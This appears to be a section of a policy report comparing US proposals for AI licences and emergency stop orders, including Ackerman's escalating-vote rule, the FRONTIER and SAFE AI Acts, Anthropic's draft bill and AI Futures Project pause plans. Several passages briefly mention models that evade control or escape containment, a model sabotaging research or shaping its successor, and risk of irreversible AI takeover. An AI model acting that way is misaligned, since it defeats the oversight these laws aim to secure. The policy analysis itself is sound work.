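Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, proposed a different default in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), an article about the response to terrorist attacks. The executive could act alone for a week, or for two if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for about two months. The next two-month extension would need 60 per cent, the one after that 70 per cent, and all later ones 80 per cent. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a majority for the first extension and 60 per cent for later ones.

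Suppose Congress let the executive halt all training above some compute threshold and adopted Ackerman's rule with 60-day extensions. For the table, suppose also that Congress is in session when the halt begins and that every member votes.

| Days of the halt | Who has to agree | House votes | Senate votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Executive alone | None | None |
| 8–67 | Simple majority | 218 | 51 |
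| 68–127 | 60 per cent | 261 | 60 |
| 128–187 | 70 per cent | 305 | 70 |
| Each further 60 days | 80 per cent | 348 | 80 |

The first 60-day halt would therefore need a vote within a week, and the law would have to guarantee that vote because Senate rules normally let 41 senators block one. A year-long halt would take six votes, the last three at 80 per cent. At that threshold, 21 senators could end an emergency under Ackerman's rule, whereas the National Emergencies Act lets a president with 34 loyal senators keep one going indefinitely.

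This would make a permanent emergency very unlikely, but it may not suit AI. Ackerman was thinking of a terrorist attack, after which the danger usually fades. The danger from a training run could grow during a halt, as chips accumulate and methods improve. The companies would also have to persuade only 21 senators to let training resume, so a rule against political misuse would make industry capture easier.

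Congress could avoid that outcome by passing an ordinary law, which needs 218 votes in the House, in practice 60 in the Senate, and the president's signature. From day 68, an ordinary law would need fewer House votes than another extension and no more Senate votes. The rule would in effect give Congress 67 days to decide whether it wanted a lasting restriction, which is tight but possible, since Congress passed the PATRIOT Act in less time.

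Votes in Congress make sense for a halt that affects the whole industry, but they are much less suitable for an order against one model, because members would be voting on a named company that might have donated to them or to their opponents. A court is a better place to decide whether such an order should continue.

### Courts, classified evidence and compensation

Fast judicial review lets a company expose a false or vindictive order. It need not delay the stop if the order stays in force while the judge decides. The Kill Switch Act would send cases straight to the federal appeals court in Washington but would not set a deadline for a ruling. The same court took seven months in the TikTok case. The Supreme Court then decided within a month of agreeing to hear the case, because the ban was about to take effect. Under a two-week limit, a court would have ruled on the June order before the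 government lifted it, though a judge working that fast would need a technical adviser.

Some of the evidence will be secret. A classified hearing lets a judge check it without publishing it, so officials can't use secrecy to avoid review altogether. But a judge who hears only the government's side may miss its mistakes. Anthropic could not have argued that weaker models found the same flaws if officials had told it nothing about the evidence. In 2014 the appeals court in Washington ruled that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence behind President Obama's order to sell its wind farms near a naval site. An AI law could go further and give a few lawyers and engineers at each frontier developer security clearances in advance, since arranging them after an order would take most of the two weeks.

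If the government had to compensate companies for mistaken stops, it would bear some of the cost of its carelessness. This may make officials hesitate to issue an order, though it doesn't slow the order directly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $9 billion on research computing in 2025. At that rate, a 60-day halt could idle around $1.5 billion worth of computing. That is 150 times CAISI's yearly budget, so compensation would have to come from general federal funds. The loss would be smaller if the company used the chips to serve customers during the halt.

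The law would also have to define when a stop order counts as a mistake. If a model has a one in ten chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, so stopping it at a cost of $1.5 billion is clearly worthwhile. Yet nine in ten such orders would turn out to have been unnecessary. If officials had to pay whenever no danger materialised, they would often pay for good decisions. It would be fairer to compensate a company only if the evidence available at the time did not justify the order, and to cover direct costs but not lost profits.

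### Equal treatment of frontier companies

A rule that binds all frontier companies equally makes it harder to single one out. If officials stop a model because it can do something dangerous, they should have to explain why a rival's model with the same ability is still on sale. In June, Anthropic said eight other models could reproduce the most serious result in the Amazon report. A duty of equal treatment would have forced the government to dispute that claim, restrict the American models among the eight as well, or drop the order.

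Testing rival models before issuing a stop order would be slow, since a single model can take a week or two. Officials could instead stop the first model at once and then have perhaps 30 days to test similar models and publish the results, or the order would lapse. This procedure still could not stop a Chinese model whose weights are already public, so a company could obey an even-handed order and lose customers to a foreign rival.

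Imposing identical duties on all developers also puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because compliance takes a larger share of a small company's budget. Legislators can reduce this burden by scaling fees to a developer's size, but they shouldn't set a weaker safety standard for a small company whose model is as dangerous as a large company's.

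## Proposals that combine licences with stop orders

Several proposals would create both instruments. They differ mainly in which would start first and how much each would have to do.

### The 2024 model bill

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy published a complete model bill containing both the permits and the emergency powers Thomas Larsen had listed the year before. The blogger TheZvi reviewed it section by section in *RTFB*.

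A new agency would sort AI systems into four tiers. Systems trained with fewer than 10^24 operations would at first face no restrictions. Above that threshold, a developer would have to register its training plan and test the model every month. If the model scored 80 per cent on any of several listed benchmarks, the developer would have to stop training, because the model would then belong in a higher tier that requires permits.

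A developer in that higher tier would need separate permits for its hardware, the training run, possession of the weights and deployment. Three randomly chosen officials would decide each application within 60 days, and the developer could appeal to a board and then to the courts. The agency would have 30 months to write deployment requirements for the most dangerous tier. It would have to consider, for example, whether the developer had a mathematical proof that the system was safe. TheZvi thought no such system could currently pass, so the top tier would in effect be a ban.

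The president could also declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and Congress would have to approve anything longer. During the emergency the government could suspend permits, seize model weights, limit access to chips or halt all frontier development. Ignoring an emergency order could carry a prison sentence of 10 to 25 years.

The permits and the emergency powers would support each other. Officials would know from permit files who was training what and on which chips, and the emergency powers would cover a model that turned out to be dangerous after approval. The monthly test is perhaps the best idea in the bill, because it would stop a training run without any official having to issue an order. But the developer would run the test, and deliberately lowering a benchmark score would be only a misdemeanour under the bill, though TheZvi wanted it to be a felony.

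Will Duffield of the Cato Institute went too far in calling the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", since courts accept some permit requirements even for speech. But courts want clear standards, and this bill left most of its standards to the agency. It would even let officials consider an applicant's reputation. TheZvi, who supported most of the bill, worried that an official could use this discretion to refuse Elon Musk a permit or to keep out newcomers. Another reader, Jules Robins, worried instead that some of the checks on senior officials could get in their way. He thought the scheme would work only if those officials believed in its purpose.

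### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Because Maloy is a Republican, the Act is the only one of the three main bills with support from both parties, according to Hashim and colleagues.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes legislation that would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Jacobs calls this a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Most of the other measures would start 18 months later. Government evaluators inside the companies would then test models before internal or external deployment. The models would also have to meet federal safety standards, and the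 Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

With both stages in one statute, Congress would not have to vote again to enact the slower stage. For the first 18 months, however, the Secretary could halt a model but might not yet have evaluators inside the companies to identify which model to halt. Until they arrived, the department would depend on voluntary testing and whatever developers chose to report. Congress could reduce this problem by starting incident reports and evaluators' access to companies early, since neither requires a finished safety standard.

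Besides licences and stop orders, the draft would let CAISI require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

At the recent pace, models would go from eight-hour tasks to 146-hour tasks in 18 months on METR's measure. If CAISI allowed only one doubling every eight months, models would reach about 38 hours. Nobody knows how capable a model will be until it is at least partly trained, so a developer could exceed the limit by accident. CAISI would then have to decide whether the company must stop training, keep the model switched off for a few months or weaken it. A limit on chips or other inputs would be easier to obey, but it would become less useful as training got more efficient.

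### The FRONTIER Act

The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would license examiners instead of models. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated in June.

A developer would have to hire a licensed verifier if, over three years, it had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would judge whether the company's safety practices were good enough for its models' expected benefits to outweigh their catastrophic risk. This standard is unusual for a safety law because a model with very large expected benefits could pass despite a considerable risk of disaster. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary.

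Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would then let the Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of the model. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, a serious crime committed by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The *Washington Examiner* op-ed describes an attorney general having to ask a court to block a release, which does not match Section 8 and may reflect the June draft.

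The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, and without advance notice if the danger was too urgent to allow it. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To keep the model stopped, the Secretary would have to issue a final order before then, with written findings. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times, but only on fresh findings.

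These deadlines are tight for the government. If the developer asked for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary took the full 30 days, only five days would remain to issue the final order. If the department missed that deadline, the provisional order would lapse, and the department could not issue another on the same facts. A dangerous model could therefore return to use because the department lacked staff.

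The developer could not challenge a provisional order in court, except on constitutional grounds, until a final order replaced it. An order as short as the 18-day one against Anthropic would probably never reach a judge. But at the hearing, the government would have to justify the order, and the developer could see all the information behind it. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, though Congress would receive a copy of either within three days.

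Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act covers training, and its orders expire. Each order would also have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. An order would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer could not evade the order with a small round of retraining.

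Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent a repeat of the June directive if officials cited such a risk, but they could still use export controls by claiming a lesser danger. The president would therefore face the strictest limits in the most serious cases, which seems backwards.

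Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the bill because it leaves technical standards out of the statute. He expects verifiers to compete on quality, since no developer wants one that is slow or incompetent. But developers would choose their own verifiers, and they might also avoid strict ones. The bill's main safeguard against this is that Commerce must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has approved turn out to be inadequately protected, but by then the models may have done damage.

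King also points out two gaps in coverage. A company that spends more than $10 billion before it has much revenue would escape the verifier. And the bill defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26 operations, which officials could raise but not lower. Section 8 uses the same definition, so the emergency power would cover a smaller share of dangerous models as training became more efficient.

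The bill sets no delay for emergency orders. One small obstacle is that the Secretary would have to appoint a new under secretary for AI security and consult them before issuing an order. The verifier system would take longer to set up. The department would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, with public comment, but the fastest rule in GAO's sample took a year.

The July version would also have barred states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose, audit or report catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to this and to the lack of a whistleblower channel. Trahan's revised version, which she put forward by early December, would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version, is not formally a sponsor of the new one, though Trahan has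 said they are still talking.

### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would give developers a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed how much power officials should have or who should run the tests. By December, Hashim and colleagues did not count it among the serious bills under consideration.

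Anthropic's leaked draft restricts the government much more. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or to the outside evaluators. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft could make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. He quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, who notes that the court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public, but not how the public might suffer without one.

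Requiring a court order is defensible, since workplace inspectors need one to close a dangerous plant and a judge can act within hours. It is also understandable that Anthropic would want this protection after June. The one-sided instruction to the court is much harder to defend. The draft would also let evaluators certify themselves and never allow Commerce to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits".

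Hashim does find improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including better provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. Bot Mutiny reported that an Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies". After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the language that overrides state law.

### The bills side by side

The table includes two bills that each rely mainly on one instrument, licensing in the MONITOR Act and a stop power in the AI Kill Switch Act. The table is based on the assumption that developers could challenge decisions under the SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts through the ordinary court process.

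| Proposal | Who decides | Stage covered | If officials do nothing | First usable power | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model bill | New agency; president in an emergency | Hardware, training, weights, deployment | Developer waits for permits | Emergency powers, probably at once | Appeal board, then courts |
| SAFE AI Act (December draft) | Commerce Secretary; CAISI for growth limits | Internal and external deployment; pace of development | Model that passes tests and meets standards goes ahead | Halting orders almost at once; most measures after 18 months | Courts |
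| FRONTIER Act (July) | Commerce Secretary | Development, internal use, deployment | Model goes ahead | Emergency orders on enactment | Agency hearing; courts after a final order |
| MONITOR Act | New Commerce regulator | Release | Developer waits for approval | When the regulator can handle applications | Courts |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Models already offered to customers | Model keeps running | Probably on enactment, but only after an incident | Reconsideration, then appeals court |
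| Senate draft (September) | Federal government; details under negotiation | Release | Model goes ahead | Not settled | Federal court |
| Anthropic draft | Federal court, at Commerce's request | Release and use | Model goes ahead | When a court agrees | Court decides before the block |

Only the 2024 model bill and the MONITOR Act would clearly make a developer wait if officials did nothing. The SAFE AI Act might also do so, because a model would need testing first, but that would depend on what happens if the evaluators are late.

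None of these proposals is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

### The case for building capacity first

*Radical Optionality*, by Bullock and Christoph Winter, argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later. It starts from the view that AI could transform society within about ten years, probably for the better, but that nobody knows how or what rules it will need. It also argues that a government needs a long time to build the ability to regulate. In their view, a government that waits until the risks are obvious will be too late to respond well, but one that writes detailed rules now will probably write the wrong ones.

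They therefore recommend measures that would be useful in many possible futures. Developers would report on their systems, whistleblowers would have protection, and agencies would hire better technical staff and learn to test models. Congress would let agencies update definitions. They expect these steps to cost companies almost nothing and taxpayers a modest amount. IFP's figure of $84 million a year for a fully staffed CAISI gives a rough idea of the scale.

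A stop power could fit this plan, because Winter and Bullock want regulators to have flexible authority and an unused power imposes little burden. A general licence would not fit it yet. Bullock's views on recent bills are consistent with this. King quotes him calling the June draft "net-negative as written" and the July FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

Bullock (2026) expects people who already favour strict rules to think the plan too weak, but to prefer it to doing nothing. He expects libertarians to fear that an agency with new powers will find reasons to use them. He can't rule that out, but he thinks companies may be better off with a competent regulator if the public suddenly demands action. A reader commenting on his article adds that the Supreme Court ended the Federal Trade Commission's independence from the president in June 2026, which makes it harder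 to build an expert agency that outlasts one administration.

The plan also doesn't settle when to start regulating. A government could have excellent information and still argue for a year about whether the danger was serious enough. Licensing would also be of little use as an option if the rules took four years to write. An agency would have to draft the application rules and safety tests in advance and rehearse them with volunteers, so that Congress or the president could start licensing within weeks. This would need more legislation than a reporting law, but developers would still be free to work in the meantime.

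### The case for pausing first

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes almost the reverse. The government would start with the simplest restriction and replace it with more precise ones as it learns how to run them.

The proposal would begin with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce this by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. They would keep earning money from existing models but could not train new ones. Inspectors would only need to check how companies used their chips, not judge how dangerous a model was. The pause would not stop all progress, since companies could still prepare data for later training and make existing models cheaper to run. It would also do nothing about a dangerous model that customers were already using, so the government would still need stop orders.

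One of two longer-lasting rules would then replace the pause. The first might require a company to spend at least 70 per cent of its computing power on customers and 25 per cent on safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. Safety research is hard to tell from other research, so the company would have to publish the results and most of the code. It would then have little reason to disguise ordinary research as safety work, because its competitors would benefit too. The group still assumes that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 per cent of the computing power on them. The publishing requirement might also discourage researchers from studying the company's newest methods.

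The other rule would let companies use AI for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. Models would usually reach the public before they helped to build their successors, which would reverse the problem Helen Toner identified with release licences. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor. People who doubt that AI can speed up its own development should find this rule easier to accept, because if they are right, companies would lose little by waiting. But auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research.

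The final stage would limit risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, and the government might set a maximum of 1 per cent a month. A company could then move faster if it had good evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose safer methods even if they were less efficient.

The group derives its 1 per cent figure from an example. It supposes that AI developed at full speed would take 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Good regulation might reduce that chance to about 40 per cent while the United States stayed ahead of China. If three companies each ran an independent 1 per cent risk every month for 18 months, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42 per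 cent.

The group admits that this limit is enormously high. By comparison, the FAA allows a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A monthly limit also doesn't cap the total risk. If regulation stretched the same period to 30 months and every company stayed at its limit, the total would rise to about 60 per cent. A slowdown would reduce risk only if the monthly limit also fell or companies stayed well below it.

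Each stage also gives officials more room for judgement, and therefore for abuse. The AI Futures Project prefers risk limits if a government can apply them well, but warns that they are more vulnerable to malice and industry pressure than a fixed share of computing power, which would be the same for every frontier company. A fixed share would still affect some companies more than others. A new laboratory with no product could not use 70 per cent of its chips to serve customers, so it would have to leave most of them idle or rent them out.

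The main objection is that China would catch up. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models and methods. A purely American slowdown could therefore gain at most about a year. Some members would start slowing development aggressively now, while others see little or no benefit in doing so before AI can fully automate coding, for which their median forecasts range from 2027 to 2030. All of them would immediately try a moderate version, such as a safety minimum of 5 to 20 per cent.

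Winter and Bullock worry more about early rules turning out to be wrong, while the AI Futures Project worries more about having too little time. Both would first improve the government's access to information. The SAFE AI Act would give CAISI authority over human oversight of AI research and over the inputs to development, which could include limits on computing power. But if those powers are among the measures delayed by 18 months, they would take effect after the year that the AI Futures Project thinks the United States can spare.

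### Does an early stop power help or hinder a licence?

Emergency orders against single models would give an agency little extra time to write licensing rules, because every other developer could continue. They could still prevent some disasters while the agency wrote the rules. A halt on the whole industry would give the agency more time, but the AI Futures Project estimates that it could not safely last the full 18 months unless China also slowed down.

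Stop orders could also help officials write a better licence. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to explain each final order and say what the company had to fix. After several orders, those explanations would amount to a rough safety standard. If orders were rare, officials could learn some of the same things from drills. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, from November, criticises recent proposals for assuming that someone will recognise an imminent catastrophe, without saying what evidence would be enough or whether anyone has tested the shutdown.

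The danger is that legislators might consider the problem solved. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, said that it was "only the first step", but Congress often takes a long time to take the second. A 1906 law let the federal government remove dangerous drugs from sale, but the government did not review drugs before sale until about three decades later, after another crisis. That does not prove that the 1906 law delayed advance review, because Congress might have been just as slow without it.

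How much a delay matters depends on what share of dangerous models the stop power would catch. The invented example used earlier to compare costs assumed that stop orders would catch half, and a licence then needed 20 years to make up for four years without a stop power. If stop orders caught only one in ten, the four-year gap would cost $20 billion instead of $100 billion, and the licence would save $25 billion a year instead of $5 billion, so it would make up for the gap in less than ten months. A weak stop power is therefore the greater concern, because it could satisfy the public while preventing very little.

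If a federal stop power left states free to pass stricter rules, companies might eventually press Congress for a national licence to replace those rules. The July FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would remove much of that pressure, while the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would keep it.

Congress could avoid relying on pressure by passing the licence and the emergency stop power together, with a fixed start date for the licence. It would still have to decide what happens if the agency isn't ready by then, and would probably postpone the date rather than stop every new frontier model. As a compromise, a model could go ahead on a temporary permit of perhaps 60 days once evaluators inside the company had tested it and found no serious danger. The agency could renew the permit only after a fuller review, and could use the emergency power at any time.
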